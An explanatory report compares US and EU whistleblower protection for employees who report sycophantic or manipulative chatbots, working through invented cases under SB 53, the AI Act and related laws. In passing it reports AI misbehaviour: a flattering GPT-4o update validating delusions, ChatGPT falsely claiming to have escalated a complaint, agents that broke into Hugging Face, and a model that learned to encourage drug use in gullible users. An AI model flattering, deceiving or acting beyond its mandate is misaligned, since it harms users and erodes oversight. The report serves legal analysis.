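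### Why most manipulation is not a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. The table applies these conditions to four invented cases.

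| Invented case | Enough harm | Single incident | Listed kind of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flattering version contributes to 200 suicides over a year | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Two million users become emotionally dependent | No | No | No |
| A chatbot tricks users out of $2 billion in one unsupervised scheme | Yes | Probably | Yes, theft by false pretense |
| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 100 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

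An employee worried about the suicides might argue that releasing HH, the flattering GPT-4o update, was a single incident because it reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days. But LawAI warned that deaths that happen at different times and through separate channels might not count as one incident, and each user would have had separate conversations. Even if a court accepted the argument, the conduct would not be on SB 53's list, which does not include the California felony of deliberately encouraging someone to kill themselves.

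Emotional dependence meets none of the act's conditions. It is not a death or, usually, a serious injury, and it develops in one person at a time. The act would cover the fraud case only because the chatbot takes money on a vast scale, so it would not cover manipulation that ends a marriage.

### Three reports about a flattering chatbot

Suppose an analyst reports that a flattering version of a chatbot raised retention in an A/B test while colleagues warned that it validated users' delusions. SB 53 does not protect her, for the reasons above. Section 1102.5 protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the results disclose a violation of law, but no California statute outright forbids a chatbot to validate a delusion. Her best route is consumer-protection law, because a company that tells customers its chatbot is safe while its own staff warn otherwise may be deceiving them.

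An employee's wording could matter a great deal, because the facts she reports have to point towards a breach of the law. "We tell users that this version is safe, and our test suggests that it isn't" describes a possible violation, while "This version is making people ill" describes only a harm. She doesn't need to be a lawyer to write the report, but she would be wise to see one before she sends anything.

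A researcher whose internal estimate shows emotional dependence growing, with no evident breach of law, is in a much weaker position. Neither California law would protect his report. Luskin pointed out that California courts also let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, without meeting SB 53's conditions. But the courts look for that policy in constitutions, statutes and regulations, and he would have trouble finding a provision about dependence. His position would improve if the company had published a lower estimate than his, because he could then report that it was misleading the public.

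An evaluation that contradicts a company's public safety statements is therefore the easiest of the three to protect. SB 53 prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" and bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. Neither rule covers a false claim about flattery, because both concern catastrophic risk. An employee who reported such a claim would again depend on section 1102.5 and consumer law.

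An employee's legal protection would depend largely on how specific the company's claim was. OpenAI's promise of "more balanced behavior" after it withdrew HH would be hard to prove false. It later made a more specific claim, that making GPT-5 warmer had not made it more flattering in internal tests. There is no sign that this was untrue, but an employee could have checked it against the test results.

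### Laws a manipulative chatbot might break

California prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive ones nationwide. Both prohibitions are statutory, so a report of a suspected breach can qualify for protection under section 1102.5. They are broad, which makes them useful to an employee, but their coverage is hard to predict.

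Recent lawsuits make it easier to defend an employee's belief that a chatbot manipulates users. The Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users. The states accuse the company of deceiving adults, including by encouraging paranoia, and allege that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The claims are unproven and courts may reject them, but it would be hard to call an employee unreasonable for sharing the view of eight attorneys general.

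California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes those that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, so it is debatable whether the law covers a general chatbot like ChatGPT. Operators must make clear that the user is talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled. They must also follow a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, remind users they know are children to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

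An employee who discovered that a companion chatbot was ignoring its suicide procedure would have a clear violation to report, but one who discovered that it was making people dependent would not. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging increased use, but lawmakers removed the requirement. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from chatbots likely to prioritize validating a child's beliefs over factual accuracy. Section 1102.5 would then have protected employees who reported sycophancy towards children, without being amended.

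Each new rule about chatbots widens the protection in this way. In October 2026, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) mentioned two recently enacted laws that had not yet taken effect: SB 1119, on children's safety with companion chatbots, and SB 867, on toys that contain chatbots.

### Contractors, former employees and reporters

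Developers use contractors to rate answers and test models for dangerous behaviour, and some of these contractors will notice flattery before any employee does. LawAI concluded that both California laws do not cover contractors, though someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee. Section 1102.5 also applies to a "client employer", a business that gets its workers through a labour contractor. A rater on a staffing agency's payroll may therefore have a claim against the developer, but a freelance rater probably doesn't.

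Outside evaluators have even less protection. Ganz and Koch reported in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that lawmakers cut protections for evaluation organisations from the bill at the last minute, so a developer can use a confidentiality agreement to keep an evaluator from telling a regulator about a risk. Koch founded AIWI, the advocacy group for AI whistleblowers.

Legal protection for former employees is uncertain. Section 1102.5 forbids a new employer to punish someone for a report made in an earlier job. It is less clear whether the section protects a person who resigns, reports the old employer a year later and then faces a lawsuit or loses equity, because it mostly refers to employees. SB 53 has the same weakness. Anyone planning to report is therefore safer doing so before leaving.

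Neither law explicitly protects disclosure to the press, even when danger is imminent. The analyst could take her A/B test to the Attorney General with some confidence, but if she gave the same results to a newspaper, she could be fired and sued for breach of confidence. The outside organisation METR and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt are not on the list of permitted recipients either. If the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had relied on SB 53, their conversations with METR and Greenblatt would probably not have been protected, but warnings to their own managers about a catastrophic risk might have been.

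### The argument over the narrow scope

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill on the same subject, in 2024. An analysis by the California Legislature described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. SB 53's supporters wanted rules for the most powerful models that would not burden smaller companies. LawAI saw one advantage in limiting reports of catastrophic risk to covered employees, who are likely to judge such risks best and so make better-informed reports. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* noted that lawmakers must also protect legitimate trade secrets.

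Another argument for a high threshold is that managers might stop asking for opinions if every disagreement could become a legal claim, because staff at a chatbot company often disagree about tone, warmth and features.

Critics object that the threshold is far above anything in ordinary whistleblower law. LawAI noted that under SB 53's wording a risk of 49 deaths is apparently not serious enough to report. Luskin called the definitions unprecedented and expected companies to exploit their ambiguity in court. According to LegiPlex's summary, an early draft protected any employee who reported a critical risk. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the act was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

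LawAI considers "reasonable cause to believe" a standard test that favours whistleblowers, so Luskin goes too far when she writes that employees must show more than a good-faith concern and that this departs from normal practice. The difficulty is what the employee must have reasonable cause to believe.

The critics have the stronger argument on whistleblowing. A high threshold makes sense for deciding which companies must write safety plans, because plans cost money. Protecting an employee who warns the Attorney General in confidence puts little burden on the company, even when the employee is wrong, and the concern about trade secrets is weaker when the information stays with a public official.

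### Federal law and the bill before Congress

No general federal law protects employees of private companies who report a danger. Federal protections are tied to particular subjects, and the most useful for employees of chatbot developers is securities law. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that AI employees can use the Dodd-Frank Act when a public company, or one registered with the SEC, breaks securities law in marketing its technology or seeking investors. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. It could cover an employee who reported an evaluation that contradicted what the company told investors, but not one who reported an estimate of emotional dependence, unless the company had misled investors about it.

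An SEC rule also forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI whistleblowers relied on it when they complained about the company's agreements in 2024. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made departing staff give up their right to whistleblower awards.

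The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees, contractors and consultants immunity from trade-secret lawsuits if they disclose the information in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A developer therefore could not sue the analyst for trade-secret theft for giving her A/B results to the Attorney General. The immunity would not by itself protect her from being fired, and the trade-secret exception in section 1102.5 could weaken her protection there.

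The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill many of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, said that technology companies know much more about the harms of their products than regulators and the public do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from forcing disputes into arbitration under agreements signed in advance.

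An employee who reported a chatbot that validated delusions would have a good argument for protection under the federal bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives "sycophancy spirals" as an example of why the law is needed, and says the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. However, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators hired to test models and employees who report violations of state AI laws. Someone who reported a breach of SB 243 might therefore have to show that the breach also posed a substantial danger.

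Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it was still pending in November. At the start of December, lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill. If they leave the amendment out, its sponsors will have to reintroduce the proposal after this Congress ends in January 2027.

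Congress could also reduce protection. A bipartisan draft from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, so its whistleblower provisions could be at risk, while section 1102.5 should be safer because it isn't an AI law. By December, however, Representative Lori Trahan was reportedly rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she had drafted with a Republican colleague, so that it would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one (Politico, cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

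### New York and Illinois

New York law already comes close to what the federal bill proposes. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" as well as violations of law, and it covers former employees and many independent contractors. LawAI noted that significant harm to even one person can be enough. Employees must usually try to raise the problem with the company before going to a public body, and reports to the press aren't protected here either. The law mainly helps people who work in New York.

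New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models that takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower protections of its own, so employees who report a breach of it will rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The table shows the likely legal position of an employee who makes each of the three reports to a government agency. No court has ruled on a similar case.

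| Report | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | New York's section 740 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flattering version raised retention while staff warned that it validated delusions | Protected if it suggests deception or another violation | Not protected | Probably protected as a danger to health | Probably protected |
| Emotional dependence is growing, with no evident breach of law | Not protected | Not protected | Arguable | Arguable |
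| An evaluation contradicts public safety statements | Protected if the statements may have misled consumers | Protected only if they concerned catastrophic risk or the safety framework | Protected | Protected if it reveals a serious danger or a breach of federal AI law |

Even under the broader laws, it is debatable whether users' dependence on a chatbot counts as a danger that employees can report, because the danger has to be specific. A researcher who found that the share of dependent users had risen from 0.15% to 0.30% could more easily report it as a danger if they could also show what happened to those users.

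### Enforcement so far

There is no public record of a court deciding a retaliation claim under SB 53 or of a penalty for breaking its whistleblower provisions. The act was first tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the few kinds of conduct on the act's list, so if this one fell short, a report about flattery has little prospect of qualifying. The act's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said Newsom should have accepted the original, broader bill.

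OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. But it proposed to define those incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which would not help an employee worried about the manipulation of users.

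California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance, of unfair or fraudulent practices, and of making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order the company to change its conduct and give up any profits from the challenged practices. OpenAI objected that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The case concerns cyberattacks, but a ruling that safety promises can be deceptive would also help an employee whose evaluation contradicted their employer's claim about flattery by its chatbot.

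From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized yearly totals of the reports that covered employees have made under SB 53. The reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law.

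## Legal protection in the European Union

Employees in the European Union have broader legal protection than those in California. Their main protection is the Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019). It requires every member state to outlaw retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including consumer protection, product safety, public health and privacy.

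The EU's AI Act of 2024 added AI to this list. Its Article 87 applies the directive to reports of infringements of the act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). The European Commission confirmed that this protection would begin on 2 August 2026, according to Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Before then, the directive protected an employee who reported a manipulative chatbot only if the facts also pointed to a breach in a field it already covered.

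The EU's first amendments to the act took effect six days before that date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). These amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. The delay matters little for flattery, because the duties that a flattering chatbot might breach are in other parts of the act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, none of them to Article 87.

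### Who can report, and how sure they must be

The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, freelancers, job applicants, former staff and the staff of contractors and suppliers. A freelance rater who reported a breach would have a claim in Lisbon but probably not in California. The directive also protects organisations the person works for and counts cancelling a contract as retaliation. A developer therefore could not lawfully drop an evaluation company over a report by one of its testers.

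To be protected, employees need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers. They can report a reasonable suspicion, including one about a breach that is very likely to happen, so an analyst need not wait for the chatbot's launch. Conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose also counts as a breach. Anyone who knowingly reports something false faces penalties.

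If the company then dismisses the analyst, she has to prove only that she made the report and lost her job. The court must presume that the company retaliated, and the company must prove that it had justified grounds for dismissing her. In California she would first have to show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. The presumption would matter most when the two sides give conflicting accounts, as Ryan Beiermeister and OpenAI did.

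Under the directive, an employee is also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. Neither an employment contract nor an advance agreement to use private arbitration can remove these rights. Employees are not liable for copying documents, as Frances Haugen did, unless the copying is itself a crime. Because of the necessity requirement, the analyst could justify handing over her test results, but probably not the code for the reward model.

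### When an employee can go to the press

Unlike the California laws, the directive explicitly protects an employee who goes to a newspaper after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little.

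The three months an employee may have to wait before going to the press is long compared with how long a chatbot version may be in use. HH, the flattering GPT-4o update, lasted about four days. OpenAI then restored an earlier version, GG, which was the default for 100 days. An employee who reported GG on the day it was restored could have gone to the press about a week before GPT-5 was released, if the authority had done nothing.

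To go to the press sooner, she would have had to argue that the danger was imminent. That argument would be strong for a chatbot that praises people for stopping their medication, but weak for a slow rise in emotional dependence. Koivula and Koch write in their guide to the directive that member states have implemented the press option differently, often as a last resort.

### The ban on manipulative techniques

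Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act comes closer to prohibiting user-pleasing manipulation than any of the American laws. It has applied since February 2025, and companies that breach it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their annual worldwide turnover, according to Pingen (2025). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the act with the changes marked, shows that the Omnibus did not change the wording of the ban. The Omnibus added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which apply from 2 December 2026.

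A company breaches Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act if its AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others.

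Users can read flattery, so it is not subliminal, and the argument would be about whether it is purposefully manipulative. A developer that rewards thumbs-up ratings can reply that it wanted helpful answers and got flattery by accident. The ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not their objective, and the act's recitals explain that a provider need not intend harm, but the word "purposefully" must still be given some meaning. Internal records could be decisive, since a company can't easily call flattery an accident if its testers pointed it out and managers launched the version anyway because users kept coming back.

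Deception may be easier to establish. ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had escalated his complaint within OpenAI. A company could still describe one false statement as an error rather than a technique, so an employee would need to show that the chatbot made such claims regularly.

A controlled experiment can show that flattery changed people's decisions. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, messages from people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were 25 percentage points less likely to contain an apology or an admission of fault. This suggests that the choice of chatbot changed what at least 25 in every 100 people wrote, though nobody could identify which people. To apply the word "otherwise", a court would have to decide whether to compare the flattering chatbot with a candid one, with the previous version or with no chatbot at all. The last comparison might favour the company,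 because Conlon and Schwardmann found that consulting a chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings.

### Why significant harm is hard to prove

An unresolved quarrel is unlikely to count as significant harm under the AI Act. The act's recitals describe such harm as a sufficiently important effect on someone's physical or psychological health or finances, and they include harm that builds up over time. Including gradual harm suits chatbots much better than SB 53's requirement of a single incident, because emotional dependence and delusions can take weeks to develop.

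Harm need only be reasonably likely, but it is unclear how this applies to a small risk spread over many people. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07%, OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, to 0.08%. Among ten million European users, that would be 1,000 more people. Each user's risk would rise by only one in 10,000, so few judges would call harm to any particular user likely, but harm to some of the ten million would be almost certain. The article refers to harm to a "group of persons", which supports looking at the total.

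The company might not be able to detect this change. By the usual rule of thumb for A/B tests, it would need about 1.2 million people in each group, and classifier errors would raise that number. Even a clear difference would not link the harm to the technique, because HH differed from its predecessor in several ways besides how much it flattered users.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the system uses no manipulative technique. A chatbot that encouraged delusions in people with a serious mental illness might be covered. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to encourage drug use and violence in simulated users who seemed gullible, but the article does not list gullibility.

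The Commission's guidelines on the prohibited practices run to well over 100 pages, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. They are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case needs its own assessment. An employee therefore can't be certain in advance that a flattering chatbot breaks the law. To be protected, she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it does, while the regulator would have to prove the breach.

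### What developers of the largest models must assess

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. An employee who knew that her company had skipped a required assessment could report the omission without proving harm to anyone.

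She would first have to argue that flattery is a systemic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has that reach. But Williams and colleagues produced manipulation with a small model, so a company could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced ones.

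The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. It explicitly requires developers that sign its safety chapter to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Developers that have not signed must still comply with Article 55 of the act.

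The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, achieved by "targeting" either large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasizes long conversations and people who cannot reasonably detect the influence, which fits users who are pleased with a chatbot and don't notice its effect on them. But "strategic" and "targeting" describe a propaganda campaign better than a chatbot that has learned to agree with everyone. An employee might do better to cite public mental health, which the code gives as an example of what signatories should consider when they list other risks.

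The code also requires developers to report individual cases. If a model's involvement led to serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, the developer must notify the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within 15 days of learning of that involvement, or within ten days if someone died. The same deadlines apply if the developer suspects the link with reasonable likelihood. An employee who knew that colleagues had linked one user's breakdown to the chatbot but had told nobody outside the company would have a specific failure to disclose. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

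Testers' impressions could also affect whether a model needs independent outside evaluations. Signatories may skip these for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, unless they know of a difference in the model's tendencies that could materially increase the risk. Notes like those of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations, would be evidence of such a difference if manipulation is among the risks.

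### The same three reports under EU law

An analyst would probably be protected if she reported that a flattering version of a chatbot raised retention and that colleagues had warned it validated delusions. She could reasonably suspect a breach of Article 5(1)(a), since the warnings make serious harm plausible, and a breach of Article 55 if the company had not assessed the risk. Developers cannot avoid the act by calling the release a test, because its exemption for research before a product reaches the market does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If the company had tested the version only on American users, the analyst would have to argue that a European launch, and so a breach, was very likely.

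The researcher whose estimate shows growing emotional dependence has an arguable case in the EU, though not in California. Article 5(1)(a) is a poor fit because it covers decisions that people would not otherwise have taken, and dependence is not obviously a decision of that kind. His best argument is that the company had to include the estimate in its risk assessment and left it out. If the company had included it and judged the risk acceptable, he might have only a disagreement with his managers rather than evidence of a breach.

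An employee is again easiest to protect when reporting an evaluation that contradicts a public safety statement. EU consumer law forbids companies from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, including its risks, and the Whistleblower Directive covered consumer law before the AI Act existed. The employee would need reasonable grounds to believe that the misleading claim had reached European customers and could affect their choices. A vague promise of "more balanced behavior" would be as hard to challenge in Europe as in California.

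### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated whistleblower channel. The office opened one on 24 November. The channel accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a developer, in any official EU language and with supporting documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which the office can ask questions and the reporter can answer anonymously. This helps someone reporting an A/B test, because officials will probably need to ask how many users took part and what the company measured.

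The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). It promises feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) reports that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and that the office needs a reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI contributed to the channel's policies, so it is not independent, but it cautioned that it could not verify the safeguards in practice. If the employer works out who an anonymous reporter is, the directive still protects that person.

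The AI Office also welcomes information about activities that could endanger health or public trust, even if they may not breach the act. The researcher could therefore send in his dependence estimate without naming a violation, but the invitation would not give him legal protection. Users have a separate complaints tool, which is not anonymous, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank. Someone in Brooks's position in the EU could use it to reach a regulator instead of a support desk.

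### Uneven national laws

A directive works through national laws, and an employee generally cannot enforce it directly against a private employer. Koivula and Koch found that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025, but a 2024 Commission report had concluded that several needed to improve their laws' coverage of breaches and protection against retaliation. Each country also decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports.

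Some countries may be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly, so an employee could argue that she is protected even where national law does not mention AI. She would be safer if her report also described a breach of consumer law, which the directive has covered from the start. Koivula and Koch expect the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which can pass the case on to the AI Office, but they noted that Ireland, where several American developers have offices, had not yet named an authority to receive reports about AI.

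### An employee in San Francisco

The AI Act applies to American companies that offer chatbots in the EU, but Article 87 does not protect all of their staff. Koivula and Koch explain that it protects only people whose working relationship is governed by EU law, which includes those who work in the EU under a foreign contract and those who work elsewhere under an EU contract. An ordinary employee in San Francisco fits neither case. AIWI confirms that she could use the AI Office's tool, but she would have no EU protection against retaliation.

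Her position under American law would also be uncertain. California's section 1102.5 protects reports of suspected breaches of American law, so a report that cited only the AI Act would probably not qualify. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, which may not include officials in Brussels. AIWI suggests that she might gain protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission if her evidence shows that the company materially misled shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure, and AIWI advises seeing a lawyer first.

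The code offers her a little more protection. One of its signs of a healthy attitude to risk is that a company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, wherever that person works. But this is only an example of good practice in a voluntary code, and an employee could not easily sue over it.

The table compares the two systems for someone who reports to a public authority.

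| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and former staff, if EU law governs the work | Employees; uncertain for former staff; most contractors excluded |
| What they can report | Suspected breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Suspected breaches of American law; for some employees, catastrophic risks |
| Proof after a dismissal | The company must justify the dismissal | The employee must first show that the report probably contributed |
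| Going to the press | Protected if authorities fail to act or in some urgent cases | Not explicitly protected |
| A/B test with warnings about delusions | Probably protected | Protected if it suggests deception or another violation |
| Rising estimate of dependence | Arguable | Not protected without an evident violation |
| Evaluation that contradicts a safety statement | Protected if the statement may have misled consumers | Protected if the statement may have misled consumers |

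## What regulators, boards and outside evaluators can do with a report

Suppose the analyst in the earlier example has reported her A/B test, in which the new chatbot version raised return visits but made users twice as likely to regret ending a friendship on its advice. Her report can change the product only if someone who receives it can check the result and has the power to act on it.

### What each recipient can do

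The company's board has the widest powers. Directors can read any record, order a longer test or stop a launch without having to show that anyone broke the law. But they are responsible for the company's finances, and most of what they know about a product comes from the managers who want to launch it. The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires does not cover flattery, so the analyst would probably have to write directly to a director.

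California's Attorney General can subpoena records before suing, as he did with OpenAI in October 2026. LawAI pointed out that he has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, so a report would have to suggest a violation such as deceiving customers. California is seeking $2,500 per violation in its lawsuit over OpenAI's cyberattacks, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). At that rate, a company that misled a million customers could owe $2.5 billion if a court counted each customer as a violation.

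California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires from developers. LawAI found that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. Developers would also not have to report flattery to it.

The EU's AI Office has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can request documents, get access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask the developer to withdraw the model. A developer that gives inaccurate information can be fined for that alone. The office enforces the ban on manipulative techniques when the same company makes both the chatbot and the underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities handle most other systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency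 requirements* (2026), so a report about a companion app built on another company's model would usually go to them.

The AI Office prefers to begin with discussions with the developer, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. These may solve a problem without a legal fight, but a flattering version could stay in use while they continue. Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to meet the duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, one such model, from ChatGPT well before that deadline.

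The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that the agency has since opened an industry-wide investigation of AI laboratories. The FTC normally keeps investigations confidential, so the analyst might hear nothing for years.

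| Recipient | Can it get the A/B results? | Can it test both versions? | Can it force a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's Attorney General | By subpoena | Public versions; others through legal process | Through a court or a settlement |
| Office of Emergency Services | Only if the company reports them | No clear power | No clear power |
| EU AI Office | By formal request | Yes, by requiring access | Yes, if the chatbot breaks the AI Act |
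| FTC | By compulsory order | Public versions; others through legal process | Through a legal case or a settlement |

### Action on flattery so far

State attorneys general have gone furthest. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in separate cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so these are not eight independent investigations. Arizona accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic" (Fox 10 Phoenix, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). The eight states want courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT operates, pay penalties and give up profits from young users who came to harm (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026).

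Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company designed ChatGPT to agree with users because longer conversations produce more data and more paid subscriptions, ArcaMax reported. Its evidence includes OpenAI's own April 2025 statement about GPT-4o and a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, according to PPC Land. The Post found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This ratio is weak evidence of flattery, since the correct answer to many questions is yes, and it cannot show why OpenAI trained the model as it did. The analyst's records could help show a company's motive.

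No court has ruled on these claims, and there is no public record of a fine or order against a chatbot developer under the EU's ban on manipulative techniques. Cases like these can take years. Several states, including Nebraska, received Frances Haugen's documents in 2021, but state attorneys general did not reach their settlement with Meta until August 2026. Nebraska is now among the states suing OpenAI.

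### How a tip becomes proof

The analyst's report is only a tip until someone else can check it. The first task is to preserve the evidence, because companies routinely delete old data. An authority can write to the company and tell it which records to keep. American companies that expect a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence even if no authority has written to them. The analyst can help by listing the relevant files, where the company stores them and who works with them.

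The employee should also give the experiment's internal name and dates. If an authority asks for "tests of emotional harm", the company's lawyers may decide that a test of return visits doesn't count, which would be harder if the request named the experiment. But a request for that one test might expose her if few people had opened the results. The authority could protect her by asking for every test the company ran that quarter.

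The authority would then request the data, including the number of people in each group, the survey's exact questions, how many people replied and what the company had decided to measure before the test began. It would need each participant's results with names removed, not just a summary slide. Messages about the launch would show who had seen the results. To prove deception, the authority would also have to compare the dates of those messages with what the company was telling customers at the time.

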